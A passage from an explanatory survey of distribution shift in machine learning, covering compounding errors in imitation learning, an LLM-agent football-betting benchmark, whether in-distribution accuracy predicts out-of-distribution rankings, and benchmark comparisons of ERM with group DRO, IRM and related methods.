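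Now ε is the error rate on situations that the model itself produces. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the total loss is at most about uεT, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. With u at 3 and ε at 1%, the total loss over 100 steps is at most about 3, instead of 37. The proof relies on keeping regret low, which retraining on all the data so far does, even though each round's data depend on the current model, as in performative prediction.

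The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u is as large as the number of remaining steps, and the cost can again grow with the square of the number of steps. The learner's error rate may also exceed 1% in the more varied situations it meets. DAgger also requires an imperfect model to act, in the world or in a simulator, and an expert to label the situations it reaches.

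### A simulated football season

Baby and colleagues, citing Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark of change over time, note that methods which keep updating a neural network can perform poorly under distribution shift. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents, which write and run programs over many steps, by having them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season.

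An agent starts with a bankroll, scaled here to £100,000, and match records going back to 1993. On each of 120 matchdays it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, and it can bet on the result or on the number of goals. It must place at least one bet, even if only for a penny. It then receives the results and new player statistics, which it can use to update its model. The agent has no internet access. Grady and colleagues ran each of five leading models five times.

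| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The order of the top two models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in an earlier version with three runs per model, according to Jacobs in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*. In the later version, the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

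Many agents tested their strategies on past seasons, found a profit and then lost money in the new season. Drift is one explanation. Luton Town, for example, had just won promotion and had no Premier League matches in the data. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling promoted teams. One GLM-5 agent recognised that its apparent advantage on Luton's matches was an error and stopped betting on them, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

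Other explanations do not involve drift. An agent that tries many strategies on the same past seasons will probably find one that made money by luck. Grady and colleagues also found 7 runs in which the correct answers had leaked into the agent's tests or predictions.

Runs in which the agent kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never adapted. This comparison mixes the effect of adapting with differences in ability between models. The adaptive runs that Grady and colleagues identify came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which lost about 10% on average over all their runs. The figures therefore do not show that adapting helped either model.

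Some failures resemble the imitator's. As its record of the session grew, one Kimi K2.5 agent became unable to format its commands and sent the same broken one about 50 times. Another wrote a correct rule for limiting its stakes but failed to apply it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. Because the bankroll carries over, one such mistake affects every later bet. But Grady and colleagues did not measure an error rate per step, so their results cannot show whether the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

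The main objection is that betting is a narrow test, since a model can be useful for other tasks, such as diagnosing pneumonia, without beating a market. To make a profit, an agent has to forecast better than the bookmakers by enough to cover their margin of about 5.3%. An agent that followed every change in the league as well as the bookmakers did would still lose about 5% of each stake on average. The closing odds may also reflect team news that the agents did not receive.

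Grady and colleagues reply that the agents made poor use of the data they had. On the bets they placed, the probabilities they estimated were less accurate than those implied by the odds. People with experience at betting funds wrote a 52-point scale for judging strategies. The best model scored 26.5% on it, and a human specialist scored 73.1%. When three Claude Opus 4.6 agents could read the scale, their score rose to 55.0% and their average loss fell to 0.7%. Giving the model more than 30 research papers did not help.

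The human comparison is limited, however. The specialist made 5.1% from only 39 bets, which had a 38% chance of losing money overall by the specialist's own probabilities. All 25 runs also covered the same season, so they are repeated attempts at one example. The models' training data extended past the end of that season, which should have made the task easier if it had any effect.

The experiment shows that these models did badly at a long task in a changing environment. It cannot isolate how much of the loss was due to drift, because Grady and colleagues varied the agents' instructions, reading material and software, but not the amount of drift. It also could not test performative effects, because the odds were historical and the agents' bets could not move them.

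### How long a fixed distribution lasts

Defenders of a fixed Q can reply that Q only has to be a good approximation until the next test. Baby and colleagues assume something similar when they treat the data within each batch as i.i.d. and let the distribution change between batches. For example, yearbook fashions hardly change in a month, so a classifier should do about as well on next month's photographs as on this month's.

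The length of the period matters because a short one supplies few examples and a long one includes old data. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 random photographs from deployment each week, and the true error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. The table uses the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality, √(3.69/2n), which is wider than the approximation based on the variance. All figures after the first column are in percentage points.

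| Weeks averaged | Hoeffding margin | Lag behind the current week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

About eight weeks of data is best here. A year of data gives a reassuringly small margin of error, but the estimate is off by about 5 points because it is out of date.

In practice the developer does not know the rate of drift. Baby and colleagues' method uses the data to estimate how far back to look when measuring a model's accuracy. It compares the model's accuracy over the latest stretch of data with its accuracy over a stretch twice as long. If the two agree within their margins of error, it doubles the period and compares again, and it stops when they differ. The method runs several copies of the model, each trained from a different starting date, and uses these accuracy estimates to choose or combine them. It consistently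 improved accuracy on the image and text datasets tested. But it needs correct labels soon after each prediction, which a hospital waiting for biopsy results may not have.

Before release, a developer can also look for drift with the time-ordered split that Seldin suggests for product reviews.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest checking for performative effects by collecting data after deployment, fitting a new model to it and seeing whether the new model does better. In the forecasting example, the data averages 15 after the first publication, which shows that a forecast of 10 is not stable. This check alone would not distinguish the model's influence from outside drift. Releasing the model in only some towns, chosen at random, could separate the two, provided that the towns do not affect each other.

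A developer can test an agent that takes many steps by letting it act for itself over complete runs, assuming that it behaves the same way in trials as in use. The margin of error then depends on the number of independent runs, not the number of steps.

All these checks use past data, so they can show that a fixed distribution has been a good approximation so far, but not that it will remain one. Baby and colleagues acknowledge that any method will make unavoidable errors when new data differ greatly from everything before.

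## Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

Model A has a lower error rate than Model B under P (3.8% against 4.4%), but a higher one when half the photographs were taken at night (11% against 6%). Both models are hypothetical, and defenders of ID testing can fairly ask how often the ranking of real models reverses like this.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know its *level*, the accuracy it will have in deployment, while a developer choosing which of several models to release needs only their *ranking*. Even if ID scores overstate every model's accuracy by ten points, the best model can still have the highest score. If rankings usually stay the same when the distribution changes from P to Q, the developer can choose a model using data from P and needs data from Q only to measure its accuracy there.

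When only the proportions of known groups change, a model that is better in every group still ranks higher, because its average error is lower whatever the proportions. The ranking of models A and B can reverse because A is better by day and B is better at night.

### The rebuilt test sets

The first large body of evidence favoured ID testing, at least for rankings. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, examined whether years of reuse had inflated scores on the test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds. Recht and colleagues built new test sets from the same image sources, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

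Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. A model that was one point better on an old test set was usually more than one point better on the new one. Overfitting to the old test set would have produced the opposite pattern, with later models gaining less on the new set because they were developed after more evaluations on the old one.

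Accuracy probably fell because the new test set contained more hard images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often annotators agreed that an image matched its label. On the version with the most agreement, the models did slightly better than on the original. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by giving every test image a confusion score, based on the probabilities that models assign to each class. Error rates rise with the score, and OOD test sets contain more images with high scores. Adding hard images lowers every model's accuracy, but it doesn't change the ranking as long as the better models are also better on hard images.

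### A straight line on stretched axes

Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They wanted to separate models that cope unusually well with a shift from models that are simply better everywhere, and defined

effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

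where acc is accuracy and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend of ordinary models predicts for an ID accuracy of x. Most models had little or none of it.

Accuracies bunch together near 100%, so John Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted them on a stretched scale. The *probit* of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has that share of its values below. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line,

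Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b,

on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images from other years and on photographs from new wildlife cameras.

If a is 0.8 and b is −0.3, for example, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 77% for a model with an ID accuracy of 90%. If the model's OOD accuracy is actually 82%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A second model with an ID accuracy of 95% and an OOD accuracy of 85% lies on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, but it is the better one to release because it is more accurate on both distributions. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a training method raises OOD accuracy above what the line predicts, but it can mislead a developer who uses it to rank models.

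Miller and colleagues also gave a simple case in which the line has to appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, one centred on μ and the other on −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier projects each point onto a direction w of length 1 and predicts the class from the sign of the result. The projections for the first class have mean w·μ and standard deviation σ, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(w·μ/σ) and its probit is w·μ/σ. Under Q, let the centre move to αμ + δu, where u is another direction of length 1, and let the standard deviation become γσ. The probit is now

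(α/γ) × (w·μ/σ) + δ(w·u)/(γσ).

The first term is the old probit times a constant. The second depends on w·u, the component of w along u. If u is a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, w·u is typically about 0.01, so every classifier falls near a line with slope α/γ. If α = ½ and γ = 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy drops to about 84% and one with 84% drops to about 69%, so their ranking doesn't change.

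This works only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. A spurious correlation violates that condition because the models that rely on it have directions that align with u, and the models that rely on it most lose the most accuracy. Noise that is stronger in some directions also breaks the pattern because it hurts some classifiers more than others. Miller and colleagues did find weaker correlations on some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

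Even when ID and OOD accuracy closely follow a line across many models, ID accuracy can be a poor guide to which of a few similar models will do best OOD. Suppose the probits of ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.9 across models ranging from very weak to very strong, with equal scatter all along the line. Among models whose ID probits vary only a fifth as much, the correlation is 0.38. Plots of hundreds of models, some years out of date, therefore make ID accuracy look more useful than it is for choosing among this year's best five.

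### Tests that could not have shown a reversal

The models in these comparisons mostly differed in general quality. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues compared a more varied selection and found that on some real datasets ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related. On such datasets, a developer who keeps only the models with the best ID scores may throw away the most robust ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

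*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection, that the popular OOD datasets show the line because they contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this with a dataset of lung X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If a second hospital also contributes X-rays from after treatment, such a model will score highly at both hospitals, but the resulting line doesn't show that relying on tubes is harmless.

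Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance. In an earlier version of the work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition is that the unstable feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. Where the conditions hold, the strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears, but most of the leading datasets they audited still had it. They recommend prioritising datasets without it and looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change unstable features' correlations with the label.

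That is good advice for testing methods against spurious correlations, but it does not establish how often rankings change in deployment. Datasets chosen because they lack the line cannot be used to estimate that frequency, because the selection determines the result. Answering the developer's question requires a representative sample of deployments, including those in which every shortcut still works. The X-ray example does, however, show a weakness in the evidence from averages. At the second hospital, the model that looks for tubes may have the highest overall accuracy while missing the collapsed lungs of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

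### How pooling produces a line

An average can rise while most of its parts fall, as the table shows for two hypothetical models at a new hospital.

| Accuracy | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| ID test set | 70% | 90% |
| New hospital, group 1 (77% of patients) | 70% | 66% |
| New hospital, group 2 (23% of patients) | 40% | 90% |
| New hospital, all patients | 63% | 72% |

The stronger model is 4 points less accurate on group 1, which contains more than three quarters of the patients, but 50 points more accurate on the smaller group. Its pooled accuracy is therefore higher, which matches the ID ranking. Plotting a thousand models that vary in the same way would give a rising line for the whole hospital and a falling line for group 1.

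*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches existing test sets for groups like this. Its method, OODSelect, needs no information about which examples belong together.

1. Train many models on the ID data and measure each one's accuracy on a held-out ID set.
2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
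3. Fix a subset size and search for the OOD examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Check the correlation with models that the search did not use.

In the most striking case, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays by whether they showed any abnormal finding. The models were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60. Such subsets varied greatly in size. The next table gives the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

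| Dataset | What changes | Share of the OOD test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic group | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Hospital | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | Source of the photographs | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Hospital | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Camera location | 25% |
| PACS (objects) | Artistic style | 6% |

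MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, but the paper's evidence is weaker than that. A correlation of −0.60 means that models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions. It doesn't mean that the best model came last or was wrong about most of those patients.

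The size of the subset can also mislead. Adding X-rays that every model classifies correctly raises all the accuracies without changing their order. If models with higher ID accuracy do worse on 15,000 X-rays, adding 40,000 that every model classifies correctly would leave the negative rank correlation unchanged. The number of patients who would be better off with a model of lower ID accuracy may therefore be far below 55,000. To know how much the reversal matters, one needs the difference in accuracy between the models, which a correlation doesn't give.

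The check on unused models partly addresses the concern that a search through so many subsets would find a negative correlation by chance, since a subset that suited only the first set of models by luck would not have kept it on the unused ones. The correlation weakened but stayed negative when the search and the check used different families of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method is not just collecting hard cases.

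It is less clear who the patients in the subset are. The share of X-rays with no finding was 39% in the subset and 38% overall. The share with a condition in the category "pleural other", which covers disorders of the membrane around the lungs, was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. These differences are too small for a hospital to tell from its records which patients belong to the subset. OODSelect can reveal a problem that a pooled score conceals, but it needs labels for the OOD data, so a developer who has only ID labels cannot use it. A developer can guard against some of these hidden problems by naming groups in advance and reporting the worst-group error.

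The reversal may also be limited to models trained on fairly narrow data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and were not trained specifically for these tasks. The models' accuracy on the ID data correlated strongly and positively with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets may be equally unlike the models' training data, or both may have been included in it.

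### A field test in two mines

An ID ranking can fail even without pooling. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) used ordinary smartphones to locate people underground, where satellite positioning does not work. Ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each stretch of a mine. A neural network takes up to 14 seconds of readings from the phone's magnetic sensor and predicts which stretch the person is in and, usually, which direction they are walking. The network had 95 possible answers in the first mine, a historic silver mine in Germany.

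The team trained each of 112 configurations under three splits of the data. The first was random, the second held out a phone, and the third held out a person along with the phone. The score is precision, the share of predictions of a location that are correct, averaged over the locations.

| Test data | Median precision | Rank correlation with random split: all 112 | Without 16 failures | 83 best on random split |
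|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 | | | |
| New phone | 0.797 | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| New person and phone | 0.532 | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.65 |

The random split greatly overstated out-of-distribution accuracy and was no better as a guide to how the configurations ranked. The weak positive correlations disappeared without the 16 configurations that received only the total strength of the field and failed under every split. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlation was negative, so choosing among them by random-split score would probably have been worse than choosing at random.

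One cause was extra data on the phone's tilt. In the second mine, a former uranium mine, adding tilt data raised precision by a median of 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. Tilt presumably depends on how a person is carrying the phone at that moment, so it helps the network match a test reading to a neighbouring one from the same walk but doesn't help with anyone else.

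The random split made such matching easy because Platte and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows. At their main setting, consecutive windows shared 699 of 700 readings, which is the same problem as with neighbouring video frames. A fairer ID test would hold out whole walks by the same people with the same phones, but no stage of the study does this. The result is therefore strong evidence against the random split as people commonly use it, but weaker evidence against ID testing done well.

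The rankings for a new phone and for a new person had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.82 without the 16 failures. Part of that agreement is expected because the test with a new person also used a phone that was absent from training. Even so, a developer who could not recruit another person would have ranked the configurations far better by testing on another phone than by adding more data from the first. An OOD test can be useful even if its shift differs from the one of interest, provided that it removes the same shortcut.

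The models could still be useful despite the poor rankings. The team returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone that had not existed during training and a person whose data the models had never trained on. One configuration was trained 299 times, and in about 95% of those runs it had a precision of at least 0.39, counting only the 42 locations and directions that were still accessible. A precision of 0.39 is about 16 times the level of chance.

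### Random, grouped and time-ordered splits

*Beyond IID* (2026) gives the same rule as the one above for medical images, that a split should copy what will be new in use. The same data can therefore need different splits. In one example, Alice and Bob share a table of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators, so the transactions she must judge come from the same historical pool as the labelled ones. A random split is right for her, and a time-ordered one would unfairly penalise her models. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he must train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would overstate how well his models will do.

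Alice's transactions are not independent, since one thief may have made several of them. Her split is still sound because the training and test examples are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. A model that will be used on new customers or countries needs a grouped split instead. Many applications involve both new groups and a later period. Developers of these applications should hold out both, because a grouped split does not separate earlier data from later data, and a time-ordered split leaves the same customers in both the training and test sets.

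Which model performs best can depend on the size of the dataset and the kind of split it needs. *Beyond IID* compares 11 models on 142 tables of data. Three of them are *tabular foundation models*, networks pre-trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table by reading its labelled rows as input. They did best on small datasets and on those that suit a random split, but fell behind conventional models on large datasets and on those that need a grouped split. They also seemed weaker on time-ordered data, but more than half of those datasets had over 100,000 training rows, and time order made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for size. The study reports these weaknesses even though several of its researchers develop tabular foundation models themselves.

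Comparisons between different datasets are only indirect evidence, because the grouped datasets may be unusual in other ways. The study made a more direct check by rescoring the models on two grouped datasets with a random split. The rankings from the grouped and random splits had a Kendall correlation of 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. If there were no ties, about a quarter of model pairs changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second. The study presents these two datasets as examples, so they cannot show how common such changes are.

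The split used for tuning mattered much less than the split used for the final test. Dividing the training data at random to choose a model's settings gave the same final ranking as dividing it to match the application, although the matching division gave better accuracy on average. A team that has time to match only one split to the application should choose the final test split.

### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

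Unlabelled data from Q are often easy to collect, and developers can use them to estimate OOD accuracy in several ways. One method uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The developer chooses a threshold so that the share of ID examples with confidence above it equals the model's ID accuracy. The predicted OOD accuracy is the share of unlabelled OOD examples above the same threshold. Another method uses the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other. When models' ID and OOD accuracies follow a line, their ID and OOD agreement rates tend to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the developer can estimate the line from the agreement rates.

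Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changes | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
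| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work best on corrupted images, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They do badly on groups for which a spurious correlation leads to the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that models trained on CelebA label blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method based on confidence predicts that these labels are correct. The agreement method fails for a similar reason when models make the same mistake. The failure disappeared on ordinary image categories without a strong spurious correlation. The methods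 are least reliable at detecting errors caused by spurious correlations, which are the errors a developer would most like to be warned about.

No method can close the gap completely, because concept shift can change the labels without changing the inputs. But ranking two models takes fewer labels than measuring either one's accuracy. Examples on which both models give the same answer don't affect which is more accurate, so the developer can run both on unlabelled data from Q and label only a random sample of 200 examples on which they disagree. In a task with two classes, exactly one model is right on each of these examples, and the model that is right on more than half of all disagreements has the higher accuracy. For 200 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 points at 95% confidence, so the developer can prefer a model that is right on at least 60% of them, whatever kind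 of shift produced the data.

### A study that would settle the question

On present evidence, model rankings seem most likely to hold when a shift makes the task harder for every model in much the same way, as a new collection of ordinary photographs does. They seem least likely to hold when models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut that the shift removes, such as a chest tube in an X-ray or the tilt of a phone. The name of the shift doesn't reliably predict the result. Rankings have held under some shifts called "new hospital" or "new camera" and failed under others, because only some of these shifts change the shortcut.

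These studies don't show how often each case occurs in practice, because researchers chose the datasets for other reasons. Finding out would require a random sample of real deployments. For each one, investigators would fix a shortlist of models that a competent team would consider, score them on ID data using a split that keeps dependent examples together, and then label a random sample from deployment. They would also have to record which groups to report separately before anyone saw the results, so that a search like OODSelect's could not choose the groups afterwards.

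The main outcome should be the accuracy lost by choosing on P, which is the deployment accuracy of the best model on the shortlist minus that of the model with the best ID score. For Models A and B, with half the photographs taken at night, the loss is 5 points. Correlation is a less suitable outcome because it could be low when the candidates are almost equally good and the choice hardly matters, or high because the shortlist includes a model that nobody would use. Each deployment counts as one observation, so a sample of 100 deployments would estimate, to within 14 points, the share in which the model with the best ID score loses more than, say, one point. If that share were small even within the groups named in advance, developers could choose models on P and save their labels from Q for measuring the level of accuracy on Q.

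## Do training methods built for distribution shift beat ordinary training?

A developer who expects deployment to differ from P can still train a model by ERM and report its worst-group error or its error at a new hospital. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) build a target of that kind into training. Both need group or environment labels and more tuning, so they are worth using only if they reduce deployment error by more than the same effort would elsewhere.

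### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods for domain generalisation on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM, under the same conditions in a software package called DomainBed. The seven image datasets were a coloured version of MNIST, a rotated version, and five collections whose environments are artistic styles, sources of photographs or camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each environment in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

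The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods. The columns differ in the data used to choose the settings. CORAL and MMD both push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every environment.

| Method | Held-out data from the training environments | Each training environment held out in turn | Data from the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
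| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM by a full point in any column. Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets where they make the comparison, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They attribute this partly to a larger network and heavy *data augmentation* (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). They say other methods might also improve with these techniques.

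In the first column, DomainNet alone accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.5 points by which group DRO's average trails ERM's. One of the dataset's styles, quick line drawings, is much harder than the rest, so group DRO may have put most of its weight there.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a developer who cares about the worst environment. In an example from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one model errs on half the cases in half the environments and on none elsewhere, while another errs on 30% of cases in every environment. ERM selects the first model because its average error is lower.

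### Choosing the settings without data from Q

Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing them is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method is incomplete without a rule for doing so. Held-out data from the training environments are a good basis for the choice if the test environment resembles those environments. Holding out one training environment at a time assumes that all the environments are drawn from a single distribution over environments. It also trains each candidate model on one fewer environment.

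The choice of data used to select settings made a large difference on Coloured MNIST. With held-out data from the training environments, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With data from the test environment, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. All four figures average over every choice of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average.

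The penalty therefore produced some networks that relied less on colour, but developers needed labels from the test environment to find them. In the original Coloured MNIST, the colour rule scores higher than the shape rule on held-out training data. On 20 labelled test images, however, the shape rule would get about 15 right and the colour rule about 2. From those 20 labels, the developer can learn that the relation between colour and label has reversed, and IRM was supposed to work without that knowledge. With enough labels from Q, the developer could train on them directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allowed only 20 checks on the test environment per method, and they do not regard even this as a valid way to compare methods.

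*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well other methods perform, because a spurious correlation in the validation data leads to a poor choice of settings. This is probably true for Coloured MNIST. But a developer without data from Q would have to choose settings using the same kind of misleading validation data, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

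Group labels offer a partial solution when the groups in deployment also occur in training. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that the successful ones relied on group labels to choose the model. Choosing the model by its accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels, also worked surprisingly well. Neither method of choosing is reliable when the validation set has few examples of a rare group, a problem that the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found in its experiments.

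### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether their datasets were realistic, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons would just label some cartoons. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in medicine, ecology and other fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. They chose their settings on a separate validation set with its own shift. For wildlife photographs, for example, the training, validation and test sets came from different cameras. This avoids choosing settings on photographs from the test cameras, but it requires labelled photographs from additional cameras.

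The table shows three of the datasets. The score for iWildCam is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and counts every species equally. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the in-distribution figure is average accuracy and the others are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
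|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 92.2% | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

Group DRO achieved a large gain of 14 points on CivilComments, where its assumptions held because the groups were known and one was rare. CORAL and IRM also did well there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to sampling the rare group more often. On the other nine datasets, the three methods generally failed to improve on ERM and sometimes did much worse. The ranking on Camelyon17 is uncertain because ERM's accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

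The 23-point drop on Camelyon17 may also overstate the effect of changing hospitals, because some of it could come from testing on new slides. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the in-distribution test images come from the same 30 tissue slides as the training images, while the OOD images come from ten slides at another hospital. A random split inflates accuracy in a similar way when the same patients appear in both the training and test data.

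Koh and colleagues recommend a cleaner comparison, which trains one model with some data from the test distribution and another without, then tests both on that distribution. This avoids mistaking a harder test set for the effect of a shift. When they replaced some of the training images in a dataset of wheat photographs with images from the test distribution, the score rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. On that dataset, group DRO, a method built for distribution shift, scored about three points below ordinary training (ERM).

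WILDS cannot show how often distribution shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large performance drop. According to the Stanford AI Lab, Koh and colleagues also examined data from autonomous driving, policing and computational biology, but found either no substantial drop or differences that had other causes.

### Strong spurious correlations

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about strong shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Coloured MNIST, were not designed to test for spurious correlations. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added such correlations to medical data and varied their strength. Domain generalisation methods beat ERM by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme and reversed in the test environment, a setting where ERM did worse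 than chance. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a model trained without the correlation.

Removing the correlation from the data is often simpler. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study *provenance shift*, in which the relation between a document's source and its label changes. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 notes from one clinic mention drug abuse, but only 200 of 1,000 from another. A model can lower its training error by recognising the first clinic's abbreviations, but it will then flag too many of that clinic's notes if drug abuse becomes less common among the patients there. The developer can drop 500 of the first clinic's notes that mention drug abuse, so that 20% of the notes from each clinic mention it, and then train by ERM. Tan and colleagues implemented 19 algorithms and report that removing the correlation from the training data remains a strong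 baseline. In this example, the method discards a quarter of all the notes, and the developer has to know where each note came from.

In the reproducibility study, methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes small changes to an image until the model changes its answer, then adds altered images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. The comparison probably understates how well group DRO works, because the study used it to correct an already biased model instead of training with it from the start.

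### Recent cases in which ERM loses

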